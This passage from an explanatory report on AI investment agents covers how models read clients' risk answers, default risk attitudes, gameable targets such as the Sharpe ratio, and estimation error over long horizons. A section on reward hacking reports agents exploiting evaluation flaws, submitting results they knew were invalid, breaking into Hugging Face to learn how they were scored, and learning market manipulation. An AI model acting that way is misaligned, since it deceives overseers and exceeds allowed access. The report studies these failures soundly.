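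This assumes that the model would respond to a perfectly measured attitude by 27 points per level. Bakshi and colleagues tested the assumption by telling the models that answers to the question were very reliable. Five of the seven responded almost as strongly without this note as with it, which suggests they treat an ordinary answer as a reliable one. The two Claude models responded somewhat less strongly without the note, but the reduction was much smaller than it should be under the formula. Measured this way, the swings were 2.4 to 3.3 times as large as the answer's reliability justifies.

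That factor is uncertain. Some people's attitudes probably changed between 2007 and 2009, which would put the answer's reliability above 0.47. At a reliability of 0.57, the figure from the six-month retest, the swings are 1.8 to 2.4 times too large. At 0.8, which is higher than in any single-question retest Bakshi and colleagues know of, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is about right and the other six models still overreact by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. The models may also have ignored the note or taken it as a request to give the answer more weight. Either would change the factor, but none of these uncertainties affects the swings themselves.

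### Three remedies

Bakshi and colleagues tried three ways to make the advice more consistent. They added a line to the prompt saying that about four in ten people change their answer within a couple of years. They added the client's answers to three questions about specific investments, such as how likely the client would be to put 10% of income into a growth fund. They had the adviser ask the client a clarifying question.

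A test of the clarifying question used 200 households with scripted replies. It had two versions, and in both the client's new answer is one level away from the previous one. When asked, the client says in one version that the new answer was a mistake, and in the other that the change is deliberate. A good adviser should ignore the mistake and follow the deliberate change. A model that advises without asking can't tell the two cases apart, and it moved the stock share by 33.5 points on average in both.

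| Remedy | When the new answer is a mistake | When the change is deliberate | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that answers are unreliable | Swing falls from 33.5 to 17.8 points | Models keep about half of their response | Clients who refuse all risk get 22% in stocks instead of 4% |
| Three investment questions | Not tested separately; the overall swing falls by 1.5 to 5.4 points | Not tested | Average stock share falls by 6 to 12 points |
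| Clarifying question | Swing falls from 33.5 to 1.9 points | Response grows by about 12% | Under 3 points for clients whose answer is stable |

The warning makes the models give less weight to every answer, including the sincere ones. They shift most of that weight to the client's age, and clients at both ends of the scale get portfolios closer to a generic middle one. The three investment questions reduce the swing, but for most models they reduce the differences between clients about as much, so the advice is hardly any steadier relative to how much it is personalised.

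The clarifying question works far better because it adds the missing information. The adviser asks which statement fits the client best now and, if the answer has changed, whether the change reflects a deliberate decision, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. The test is a best case, though, because the researchers supplied the question and the scripted clients always knew which explanation applied and said so clearly. In practice, an agent may not ask the question, and a client may well reply "I'm not sure".

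Another remedy is to average the answers to several questions about the same attitude, which Bakshi and colleagues suggest but did not test. In theory, using three equally good questions would raise the reliability from 0.47 to 0.73.

An agent could also infer the client's attitude to risk from conversation. *LLM-based Personalized Portfolio Recommender* (Li, Gu and Ding, 2025) describes a system that does this and updates the client's risk profile after a remark such as "I prefer safer assets this month". Because people's answers vary so much, a system that adjusts to every such remark could end up trading on the client's mood. Li and colleagues report a score of 0.89 out of 1 for how well the portfolios fit the clients, but they measured fit against the system's own reading of each client. A system that consistently misread people could therefore score just as well.

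### When the client says nothing about risk

An investor who only types "invest this $20,000 sensibly" hasn't told the agent how much risk they want. The agent then uses its model's default attitude to risk, which varies between models.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured this default in twelve models. They repeatedly offered a model two portfolios, each with an expected return μ and a volatility σ, and made it choose by producing a single letter. They then fitted a formula in which a portfolio's value is μ − β(σ² + μ²), with μ and σ in percent. A higher β means more dislike of risk. (β comes from a different formula than γ, so it can't go into Merton's rule.)

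All twelve models were risk-averse, but β varied almost fourfold, from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral-3-8B. Suppose each model must choose between a fund with a 5% return and 10% volatility and one with a 10% return and 30% volatility. The formula gives values of 4.6 for the first fund and 6.9 for the second with Qwen's β, so Qwen would choose the riskier fund. With Ministral's β, the values are 3.6 and −1.4, so Ministral would choose the safer one. An investor who gave both models the same vague instruction would get quite different portfolios without knowing why.

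The models ranked portfolios consistently, but irrelevant details affected how strongly they preferred one to another. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one of the others often shifted the odds between the original two, which could change the outcome of a close decision. Buchanan and Foster measured only immediate choices, so a model that reasons first may decide differently.

Other evidence suggests that these defaults are fairly stable traits. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models three unrelated tasks: steering a drone, prioritising patients and choosing investments. In each task the model rated the risk before acting, so the researchers could separate how dangerous it judged a situation to be from how boldly it responded. Five of the six models kept almost the same rank from cautious to bold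 in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two.

Cho and colleagues gave three older models an investor questionnaire from the broker Charles Schwab, 100 times each. GPT-4o scored as moderately aggressive, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 as moderate. Assigning a persona changed the results a lot. Gemini's average risk-tolerance score was 8 when it was told only that it had below-average wealth, and 31 when told only that it had above-average wealth. Wealth mainly affects an investor's capacity to take risk, but the model used it to infer willingness. A poorer client who wants to take risks, or a rich one who doesn't, would have to tell the agent.

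Safety training may be one reason models are cautious by default. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, trained a small Mistral model on about 180 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. They then gave it $10 and asked how much it would bet at even odds of doubling the stake or losing it. The average bet fell from $6.98 before the training to $1.82 after it. When they instructed both versions to love risk, the trained model still bet less than the original.

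The bet is weak evidence for the severe underinvestment that Ouyang and colleagues warn of. Its expected profit is zero, so Merton's rule gives a stake of zero for any risk-averse investor, and a stake of $1.82 is closer to that than one of $6.98. Their more realistic test is better evidence. Given stock and bond returns from outside recessions, the original model put 54% in a US stock fund and the trained model put in 35%.

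Later work partly supports the finding. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave a standard risk questionnaire to two small models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The tuned versions scored slightly more cautious (25.6 against 27.8 for Llama, 22.7 against 26.9 for Qwen). But they also responded more to prompts, which doesn't fit well with the idea that such training makes caution hard to override. Instruction tuning also differs from ethical training. In *AI as Decision-Maker* (2025), Ouyang, Yun and Zheng extended their own study to 50 models and found that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score went with a 2–8% fall in its risk appetite. No independent group seems to have repeated the original experiment on a current large model.

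A default matters much less once the client has stated an attitude to risk. In the tests by Bakshi and colleagues, clients who answered 10 got 48 to 72 points more in stocks than the same clients did when they answered 0. A developer can also change the default. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model towards a β of 0.0045 and then measured 0.00456 on choices it had not seen. Training a model to have a chosen attitude therefore seems feasible, at least in simple choices, but someone still has to find out the client's attitude.

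### Correcting the client or overriding the client

Whether an agent should discount an unreliable answer is partly a question about the client's autonomy. The argument for discounting has four premises:

1. A client's answer is partly attitude and partly noise.
2. A client is better off with a portfolio that fits the attitude than with one that fits the answer.
3. Facts such as age and wealth improve the estimate of the attitude.
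4. The agent has no better way to find out.

The retests strongly support the claim that answers contain noise. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that noise accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the changes between 2007 and 2009, and that real changes in attitude accounted for the rest.

The claim that the portfolio should fit an underlying attitude is more contentious. It is up to the client to say how much risk they are willing to take, and someone who says "no risk" may have made a decision rather than given an imprecise reading of something an adviser can measure better. But the same person might have decided otherwise a month later, so an agent that follows every answer exactly is partly following chance. Both points are sound, but they apply to different clients. As Bakshi and colleagues put it, moving a cautious client from 4% to 22% in stocks corrects an error if the answer was noise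 but overrides the client if the caution is real, and a single answer isn't enough to tell which.

Facts such as age and wealth improve the estimate only a little. They predict about a fifth of the variation in answers, based on what similar people tend to say. A 30-year-old who dislikes risk would get more stocks because other 30-year-olds tend to like risk. These facts also mainly affect how much risk an investor can afford to take, so using them to estimate how much risk the investor wants to take blurs the distinction that suitability depends on.

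Even if an agent accepts all this, one of the two possible mistakes costs the client more. On the earlier figures for stocks, holding only 4% when 22% is right loses the client the equivalent of about 0.4% a year, while holding 22% when 4% is right loses about 2%. If those are the only two possibilities, raising the share makes sense only when noise is more than five times as likely as real caution. The case for discounting is therefore weaker for cautious clients than the reliability formula alone suggests.

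The fourth premise is the weakest, because the agent can usually ask the client whether the new answer was a mistake, which removes most of the dispute. Asking doesn't help when the client can't say, or when an agent that trades on a timer has to act before the client replies. In that case the agent could reasonably keep to the last attitude to risk the client confirmed. If a developer wants to discount answers, Bakshi and colleagues recommend a fixed formula outside the model rather than a warning in the prompt, because people can check the formula and explain it to the client.

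The agent can fully believe what the 63-year-old says about her love of risk and still limit her to 40% in stocks, because she also said that she needs $80,000 in two years. The agent should point out that the two statements conflict and ask whether she could repay the loan some other way. If she could, her capacity for risk is higher than it looked.

Human advisers also misread clients, though often in the opposite direction. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Foerster and colleagues, in which advisers often gave similar portfolios to clients with different profiles, and a 2026 comparison by Rumpf and colleagues, in which a language model's advice was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as people's advice. The people's lower sensitivity is close to the one-third weight the reliability formula gives, but this doesn't mean they weighed the evidence well, since an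 adviser who recommends a favourite portfolio to everyone is also insensitive to noise.

It is therefore unclear whether models understand clients' attitudes to risk worse than human advisers do. Models are much easier to check, because a tester can present the same client again with only one answer changed, knowing the model won't remember the first meeting. The main audit by Bakshi and colleagues cost about $98, including its checks.

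## How an agent can meet its target and fail the investor

An agent with exact instructions on how much risk to take still needs something to measure. Market prices don't measure what the investor cares about, such as a secure retirement, so the investor or the developer chooses a *proxy target*, a measurable quantity for the agent to pursue instead. A better score on that target usually means a better result for the investor, but some strategies raise the score and leave the investor worse off. The simplest of these earn a little almost every month and very occasionally lose most of the money.

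Economists call the human version of this the *principal–agent problem*. A principal, such as an investor, delegates decisions to an agent, such as a fund manager, who knows more and has different interests. *Carrot and Stick* (Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero, 2021) distinguishes two sources of the problem in fund management: the manager has information that the investor lacks, and may prefer a different amount of risk. Both can arise with an AI agent, even though it earns no bonus, because it processes data that the investor never looks at and its model has a default risk tolerance.

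### What common targets reward

| Target | How an agent can meet it | What the investor may get |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total return | Borrow and buy a few volatile shares | A high chance of ruin |
| Beat an index | Hold nearly the same shares as the index | A 38% loss that counts as success because the index lost 40% |
| High Sharpe ratio | Sell insurance against crashes, or move to cash after a lucky start | Rare but huge losses, or savings that stop growing |
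| No losing month | Sell insurance, or hold assets whose prices rarely update | Losses that arrive late and all at once |
| A set return by a set date | Bet more as the date approaches | A chance of losing everything just before the money is needed |

Suppose an investor wants $20,000 to become $22,000 by the end of December, and in late November the account still holds $20,000. If the agent buys government debt, the account will almost certainly end about $1,900 short of the target. The agent could instead stake the whole account on a fair bet with a 91% chance of paying $22,000 and a 9% chance of paying nothing. If its score depends only on reaching $22,000, the bet is far better. Most savers, though, would rather fall $1,900 short than run a 9% risk of losing everything.

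A less obvious flaw of the Sharpe ratio is that it counts unusually large gains as risk. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) imagined analysts who always know which half of the shares in their industry will do better over the next year. On US data from 1981 to 1999, buying that half and betting against the other made a profit every year, typically about 64%, but the ratio for all industries combined was only 4.26 because the size of the profit varied. A manager can therefore raise the ratio by giving up the chance of very large gains, or by accepting a small chance of a very large loss, in return for a steady income.

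### A losing strategy with an excellent record

A strategy might gain 0.5% in 99 months out of 100 and lose 60% in the other. It would lose money on average, since its expected monthly result is 0.99 × 0.5% − 0.01 × 60% = −0.105%. But if each month's result is independent of the others, the chance that a three-year record contains no loss is 0.99³⁶, or about 70%.

In that case, $20,000 grows to about $23,900 without a single losing month. If the bad month comes once, the investor ends up with about $9,500. With a risk-free rate of 4% a year, the loss-free record has an infinite Sharpe ratio because its returns exceed that rate and never vary, but the strategy's true ratio is about −0.25.

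An agent can produce this pattern by selling *put options*. A put gives its buyer the right to sell something at a fixed price until a certain date, so the seller is in effect insuring the buyer against a fall in price. Suppose a share index stands at 100, and the agent sells one-month puts on 600 units of it with a fixed price of 90. At about $0.17 per unit, it collects $100, which is 0.5% of a $20,000 account. If the index ends the month above 90, the agent keeps the $100 and owes nothing. If the index falls to 70, the agent owes $20 per unit, or $12,000, which is 60% of the account. Real losses would vary in size but follow the same pattern.

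Option sellers can charge enough to make a profit on average, as insurers do. With a monthly income of 0.7% instead of 0.5%, the strategy would gain an average of 0.093% a month. That is still less than the 0.33% from government debt.

According to Goetzmann and colleagues, the best fixed strategy for inflating a Sharpe ratio sells puts together with calls, which are options that pay out when prices rise a lot. They give the example of Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted "the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry" in 1998. The fund had apparently sold puts on US share indices, and its manager reportedly said it could lose money only if the underlying stocks fell by more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

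### A formula that resists manipulation

In 2007 the same four economists published *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, which shows that a measure can resist such tricks under certain conditions. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, gives the formula. With γ for risk aversion, it is

Θ = 1 / ((1 − γ)Δt) × ln[ (1/T) × Σ ((1 + rₜ) / (1 + r_f))^(1−γ) ]

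T is the number of periods, Δt the length of a period in years, rₜ the portfolio's return in period t, and r_f the risk-free return in that period. The sum runs over all T periods. Θ is the steady yearly return above the risk-free rate that the investor would value as much as the actual returns. Researchers usually set γ between 2 and 4.

The formula gives large losses extra weight. With γ = 3, a normal month in the example adds about 1 to the sum and the bad month adds 6.3. The formula also treats every period separately, so moving to cash after a lucky start doesn't improve the score. A manager without special information can't raise the expected score by departing from the benchmark.

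The strategy scores −29% a year if the bad month appears at its true frequency of one in 100, but +2% on the three-year record with no losses. The second score is much more modest than an infinite Sharpe ratio, though it is still positive for a strategy that loses money. The guarantee applies to the average score over every record that could have occurred, and no formula can detect a loss that isn't in the record.

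A second check, the "doubt ratio" described by Rácz, can at least raise suspicion by comparing the scores at γ = 2 and γ = 3. If greater risk aversion barely lowers the score, the returns may be too smooth to be genuine. The ratio is infinite for the loss-free record because its returns never vary. It was extremely high for 34 hedge funds in a sample of 1,710, and other statistical tests also flagged 27 of those 34.

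### Why fees can't screen out the unskilled

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) proved that it is extremely hard for investors to pay managers in a way that attracts only the skilled ones, because a manager with no skill can copy any track record with a known probability.

Suppose interest rates are zero and the manager of a $100 fund wants to report a 10% gain. The manager sells options that pay out $110 in total if an index ends below a chosen level, and sets the level so that buyers will pay $10 for them. The fund now holds $110. With a probability of at least 1/1.1, or about 91%, the options expire worthless and the gain is 10%. Otherwise the fund pays out everything it has. More generally, the manager can multiply the fund by any factor x with a probability of at least 1/x. Repeating the 10% trick for ten years works with a probability of at least 1/1.1¹⁰, or about 39%, and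 lets the manager match a skilled rival's record without knowing how the rival earned it.

Foster and Young consider a $100 million fund that charges 2% of its assets and 20% of its profits each year. Over ten years, the unskilled manager can expect to earn about $40 million, compared with just over $80 million for a skilled manager who really beats the risk-free rate by 10% every year.

The usual reforms don't solve the problem. A *high-water mark* allows a bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak, but the fake fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses. If investors hold back the bonus for ten years, its expected value is still about $43 million, because the growth of the fund makes up for the risk of collapse. Penalties for losses require the manager to set money aside, which costs skilled managers more because they could have earned a higher return on it. Any penalty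 large enough to deter unskilled managers who don't mind risk would deter the skilled ones too. The version published in 2010, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, concludes that no pay scheme based on returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Investors also need to see the positions and strategies.

### What carries over to an AI agent

The results about measures apply fully to AI agents, because they are arithmetic and don't depend on motives. An agent that maximises its Sharpe ratio and may trade options has the same reason to sell puts as a manager who wants a good ranking. The copying result also applies, so even a long and excellent record is weak evidence of skill if the agent can sell options.

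The results about fees mostly don't apply to AI agents. An agent earns no bonus, so offering or withholding one can't change its behaviour. *Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps* (Chondrogiannis et al., 2022) shows that one-sided bonuses can put managers' interests in conflict with investors' when prices may jump, and that this conflict goes away if nobody receives such a bonus.

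But the developer may still profit from a good record, and choosing agents by their records can do the same damage as a fee. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 strategies on three years of data and keeps those with no losing month. Fifty of the 1,000 sell insurance against the same crash. There is about a 70% chance that the data doesn't include the crash, in which case all fifty pass and nearly every ordinary stock strategy fails. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive investors. Foster and Young similarly argue that it matters little to investors whether a human manager is a con artist or has only been lucky.

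One advantage of an AI agent over a hedge fund is that the agent's trades appear in the investor's own brokerage account, whereas hedge funds often keep their positions secret. This gives the investor the transparency that Foster and Young call for, provided that someone can tell from a list of options what would happen to the account in a crash.

### Three ways to end up with the wrong target

The simplest cause is a badly chosen target. An investor types "no losing months", and the agent sells puts because selling them is the best way to avoid losing months and still earn more than government debt. Nothing is wrong with the model, and a better instruction fixes the problem.

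An agent can also learn the wrong target in training. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error with a numerical reward, and the habits it produces may persist whatever the investor later asks for. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained an algorithm to trade one asset over 21 steps. The algorithm had to start and finish with none of the asset, and its only reward was cash. In their simulated market, every order moves the price permanently, but an order ten times as large moves it only 1.26 times as far. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases and then sell in a few large orders before it falls much.

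The algorithm found profitable manipulation of this kind without any model of how prices respond. It succeeded at moderate volatility, but when prices were very noisy, neither it nor a conventional method could find the opportunity. The experiment is good evidence that an algorithm rewarded only for profit can learn to manipulate a market. It doesn't show how often this would happen in real markets, because the researchers built a market in which manipulation is profitable.

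Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, argue that training language models on raw market returns produces "momentum machines", which memorise past winners and invent reasons for choosing them. They adjust the reward using a score *s*, from 0 to 1, for how well the evidence, the reasoning and the decision fit together. They multiply gains by 0.5 + *s* and losses by 2 − *s*, so a 4% gain counts as 6% with a score of 1 and 2% with a score of 0. They report less exploitation of the reward and better results when they moved the model from Chinese to US shares, but the test period was only four months. The score is also a new proxy target, assigned by another language model, and a trading model might learn to satisfy it with plausible writing.

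The third cause is an agent that tries to influence how it is scored. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines as getting a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task. Others, including Sun and colleagues, also use the term for models that learn the wrong habits from a noisy reward. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), researchers planted shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks and judged that seven leading agents hacked the reward in 57.1% of runs. Asking for valid solutions lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged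 that the agents did so mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

A tester can partly tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. If the bad behaviour stops when the investor rewrites the instruction, the target was probably the cause. If it continues under every instruction, training is the more likely cause. If it depends on whether the agent can see or reach the scoring software, the agent is probably trying to manipulate its score.

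### Evidence from backtests

A trading agent can cheat in a backtest by exploiting flaws in the software that scores it. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) lists shortcuts that a trading algorithm could learn, such as buying at a price that was not available in real time. Xia and colleagues warn that strategies built on flaws in a simulator or its cost model can fail badly on new data.

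Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, tested how well statistical tests detect such problems. He planted a strategy that used future prices and had a Sharpe ratio of 35. It passed every test, because the tests are designed to detect luck and its returns came from knowing future prices. To prevent this, his system lets language models build strategies only from approved components, none of which uses future data.

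Testing many strategies and reporting only the best is a milder way to exploit a backtest. If an agent tries 100 worthless strategies, the best one will look good by chance. By the formula Gencay uses, it should score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. With four years of data, that is a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.3 without any skill. After his system corrected for the number of attempts and tested the strategies on later data, it rejected every strategy the language models had found.

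In *Report2Alpha-Bench*, Zhang, Yang and Meng (2026) had four models develop share-picking signals over seven rounds, using market data from 2022 and 2023. The four models' signals performed about equally well on those years, but their performance differed widely on data from 2024 and 2025. On the later data, the models' final choices scored 35.9 out of 100, while a pool of signals selected by a fixed rule scored 48.4. The gap could mean that the models chose signals for their backtest scores, although their instructions were to judge candidates mainly on logic. The researchers noticed models relying more on backtest scores when the instructions left out such guidance, but they did not test this in a controlled experiment.

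The evidence on trading agents is limited. The clearest case of a trader exploiting its reward is an algorithm in a simulated market, and the best figures on deliberate cheating by language models come from tasks outside trading. None of these studies documents a language-model agent gaming its target with an investor's real money.

### Testing the remedies

A utility-based target scores all the results that could occur, using the investor's own γ, the same number that Merton's rule requires. In the hidden-loss example, an agent that maximises the average return would prefer the strategy to government debt if it believed that the bad month came less than once in about 360 months. With the manipulation-resistant formula and γ = 3, it would prefer the strategy only if it believed that the bad month came less than once in about 1,600 months. That threshold is much safer, but an agent that estimates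 the risk from three calm years may put it at zero and still choose the strategy.

Whether a limit on extreme losses works depends on how the developer measures them. A common measure, *value at risk*, is the return that separates the worst 5% of months from the rest. In the example this return is a gain of 0.5%, so the limit is not triggered. The average return over the worst 5% of months is a loss of 11.6%, which does reveal the problem if the data include the bad month.

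A stress test needs no such data, because it calculates what the current positions would lose if the index fell by, say, 30%. The 600 puts would lose $12,000. A rule that the account must hold enough cash to buy the index at 90 would allow only 222 puts and cut the loss to about $4,400, or 22% of the account. But an agent that maximises income under a 30% test has a reason to sell puts that pay out only after a larger fall. Integral's manager described almost exactly that position, so the test should include much larger falls.

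Using several measures at once helps less if they all come from the same returns. *A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) combines return and risk terms in a single reward. If all the terms were calculated from the same 36 monthly returns, none would reflect a crash outside that period. A stress test adds more than another ratio because it uses the agent's positions instead of its past returns.

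Restricting what the agent may trade is more direct. *Portfolio Performance and Agency* argues that trading restrictions are essential with human managers, who could otherwise undo the incentives in their fees. Most savers lose little if their agent can't sell options. But an agent that can borrow can produce similar returns in other ways. Suppose it makes even-odds trades, starting with $100 at stake, and doubles the stake after each loss until it wins. It has a 1 in 128 chance of losing seven times in a row, which would lose $12,700. Otherwise it gains $100. On a $20,000 account, it gains 0.5% more than 99% of the time and loses 63.5% the rest of the time, almost the same pattern as selling the puts.

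The agent can also ask the investor, as long as it describes the worst outcome along with the target. Most people can answer a question like "This would probably earn about $100 a month, but in a crash it could lose $12,000. Do you still want it?" Someone who asked for no losing months may well say they would prefer small, frequent losses. Asking works best when the investor chose the target badly. It is less reliable when the agent is trying to protect its score, because the agent also writes the question. Software outside the model should therefore calculate the possible loss from the account's positions and show it to the investor directly.

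## Planning over years when markets are uncertain

An agent that manages retirement savings has to estimate how stocks will do over the next twenty years before it can decide how much to invest. Software can't calculate this the way it can calculate what an account would lose if stocks fell by half tomorrow. Past prices are a poor guide, and an agent that relies on them too heavily can lose money even when stocks do well.

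### Plans, policies and forecasts

A *forecast* states what is likely to happen, such as stocks earning 5 percentage points a year more than cash. A *fixed plan* lists actions in advance, such as investing $500 every month until 2045. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation that might come up, such as selling stocks whenever they exceed 40% of the account.

Suppose a retiree with $100,000 plans to withdraw $6,000 at the start of every year. If the remaining $94,000 then loses 40%, the next $6,000 is more than a tenth of what is left, and the money may run out. Withdrawing 6% of the current balance instead would pay only about $3,400 that year, but it could never empty the account. A forecast can't determine whether the retiree should choose a steady income or a lasting one.

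The standard way to find a good policy is to work backwards from the last decision. The agent finds the best final choice for every amount of money the investor might have by then, then the best choice a year earlier given those final choices, and so on back to today. *Equilibrium Solutions of Multi-Period Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2018) describes this procedure as an extension of dynamic programming, a general method for problems with a sequence of decisions.

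### Why investing differs from a long software task

An agent that writes software can run a test and learn within seconds whether its last change worked. If the change failed, the agent can restore the earlier version. The rules of the programming language also stay the same while it works.

An agent that raises a portfolio from 60% to 80% in stocks may wait ten years for evidence that this was wise, and even then luck could explain the result. The economy may have changed in the meantime. The agent also can't undo a loss. After a 50% loss, the account has to double to recover, because only half as much money is invested when prices rise again.

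Business simulations have some of these features, and language models have done badly in them. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a simulated start-up for a year, with delayed feedback and early mistakes that compounded. Only three models consistently ended with more than their starting $200,000, although the best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged $1.27 million. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), 11 models allocated a company's resources, and the company survived in only 16% of runs. It always survived under the human experts, whose score was nearly twice that of the best model. That model was one of the smallest, so greater general ability doesn't seem to have helped much. Newer models would probably do better on both tests, but greater ability can't make up for missing data, which is the main obstacle in investing.

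### How little 25 years of prices reveal

Suppose yearly returns are independent and have a volatility of σ. The variance of the sum of T such returns is Tσ². Dividing the sum by T to get the average divides the variance by T², which leaves σ²/T. The typical error in the average, its *standard error*, is the square root of this:

standard error = σ/√T

With a volatility of 18% and 25 years of data, the standard error is 18/5, or 3.6 percentage points. If stocks beat cash by an average of 5 points a year in that period, the true advantage, called the *premium*, could easily be 1.4 or 8.6 points. The usual 95% range runs from about −2 to 12 points. Cutting the standard error to one point would take 324 years of data.

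Daily prices don't improve an estimate of the average growth rate over 25 years, because that rate depends only on the first and last prices. As Jacquier (2013) explained in a talk on long-term returns, only a longer calendar span makes that estimate more precise, while more frequent sampling improves the estimate of volatility. If returns follow a bell curve, 25 yearly returns give the volatility to within about 2.5 percentage points, and daily returns over the same years give it to within about 0.2 points.

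An agent could use older data, but a century-old market may have little in common with today's. It could also use information other than returns. In *Maximum likelihood estimation of the equity premium*, Avdis and Wachter (2013) added information from dividends and prices, which lowered the estimate of the postwar premium from 6.4% to 5.1%. If stock volatility is 18%, Merton's rule tells an investor with γ = 2 to hold 99% in stocks on the higher estimate and 79% on the lower one, though both estimates come from reasonable statistical methods.

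### What an overestimate costs

A percentage gain and an equal percentage loss together leave an investor with less than they started with. If $100 gains 18% one year and loses 18% the next, the average return is zero but only $96.76 is left. The loss is about 1.6% a year, or σ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of annual returns (here 18%).

Now suppose an investor holds L dollars of stocks for every dollar of savings, borrowing the difference if L is above 1. Leverage multiplies both the premium and the volatility by L, so the account's long-run growth is roughly

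growth ≈ r + L(μ − r) − L²σ²/2

Here r is the interest rate on cash and loans, and μ is the expected return on stocks. The benefit of leverage grows in proportion to L, but the drag from volatility grows with its square. Growth therefore peaks where a little more leverage would add as much drag as return, at

L = (μ − r)/σ² = 0.05/0.18² ≈ 1.5

This is Merton's rule with γ = 1, also known as the *Kelly criterion* after a 1956 paper on betting. At this leverage the account grows 3.9% a year faster than cash, compared with 3.4% without borrowing. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) names large short-term risk and high sensitivity to estimation errors as two main criticisms of the criterion.

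Suppose the true premium is 5%, but the agent's data overstate it by two standard errors, so the agent estimates it at 12.2%. It then chooses a leverage of 0.122/0.18², or about 3.8. On average the account earns nearly 19 points a year more than cash, but volatility drag is 23 points, so the account grows about 4 points a year more slowly than cash.

After 25 years, the typical account would hold about 36% of what cash would have produced, but the average over all possible outcomes would be about 110 times the cash amount because a few extremely lucky accounts raise it. An agent that maximises the average return would therefore have no reason to reduce its leverage. The formula also understates the danger because it assumes prices move smoothly, whereas a sudden fall of 27% would wipe out an account with a leverage of 3.8.

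For a single market, the chance of such a large overestimate is only about 2%. The risk is much higher if the agent picks the market with the best past returns, just as it is when an investor picks the best of many backtests. Among 20 markets with the same true premium and independent returns, the best performer's past returns would overstate its premium by about 1.9 standard errors on average.

### When the market itself changes

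The calculation so far assumes a constant premium. Suppose instead that it was 7% for 15 years and has been 3% for the last ten. The expected average over all 25 years is then 5.4%, which is 2.4 points above the current premium. An agent that knew when the change happened could use only the last ten years, but the standard error would then be 5.7 points. Combining the full record's 2.4-point bias with its 3.6-point standard error gives a typical total error of 4.3 points (the square root of 2.4² + 3.6²), so the full record gives a better estimate even though part of it is outdated.

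The agent probably wouldn't notice the change anyway, because the true difference between the two periods' averages is only 4 points and the standard error of that difference is more than 7. An agent that announces a "new market regime" after two bad years is probably mistaking noise for a real change.

A change in volatility is much easier to detect. With three months of daily prices, an agent can estimate volatility to within about 1.6 percentage points, so a jump from 18% to 36% would be obvious. If the premium were still 5%, the best leverage would fall from 1.5 to about 0.4. But the premium may also rise when investors are frightened, and the agent has no good way to check. Reducing risk when volatility rises makes the portfolio steadier, though it may give up some return.

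### Small errors over many decisions

Suppose an agent makes one decision each trading day and has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a year of 250 trading days without any is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%.

How much this matters depends on whether later decisions correct the mistakes. If an agent buys too much of a fund in March, it can check the account's holdings when it rebalances in April and sell the excess. But if it records in March that the client is 36 instead of 63, every later decision may use the wrong age, much as a wrong "late-cycle" label could spread through the team of agents in the Self-Driving Portfolio. Mistakes may also cluster, since a model that misreads one kind of fund report will probably misread the next. Clustering makes a year without mistakes more likely, but it also means that a year with one mistake will probably have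 several.

### When the investor departs from the plan

A plan can also fail because the investor no longer wants to follow it, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call this *time inconsistency*. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, traced it to how people discount the future. Suppose a saver gives spending this year full weight and spending in any later year half weight. If offered $1,000 to spend next year or $1,500 the year after, the saver plans to wait for the $1,500, because both amounts get half weight. A year later, the $1,000 counts in full and the $1,500 counts as $750, so the saver takes the $1,000. Strotz showed that the conflict disappears only if the person discounts all future dates at a constant rate.

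According to Strotz, someone who expects this conflict can respond in two ways. *Precommitment* means removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it earlier. *Consistent planning* means choosing the best plan among those the person will follow.

Investors can be inconsistent without being impatient. *Equilibrium for regular-singular control under mean-variance criterion* (2026) lists distorted probabilities and *mean–variance* goals as other sources of inconsistency. Mean–variance goals reward a high average result and penalise its variance. Suppose an investor has $100,000 and two years. Each year, a risky fund gains 20% or loses 10% with equal odds, and cash earns nothing. With wealth measured in thousands of dollars, the investor scores a plan as the average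 final wealth minus 1/36 of the variance of final wealth.

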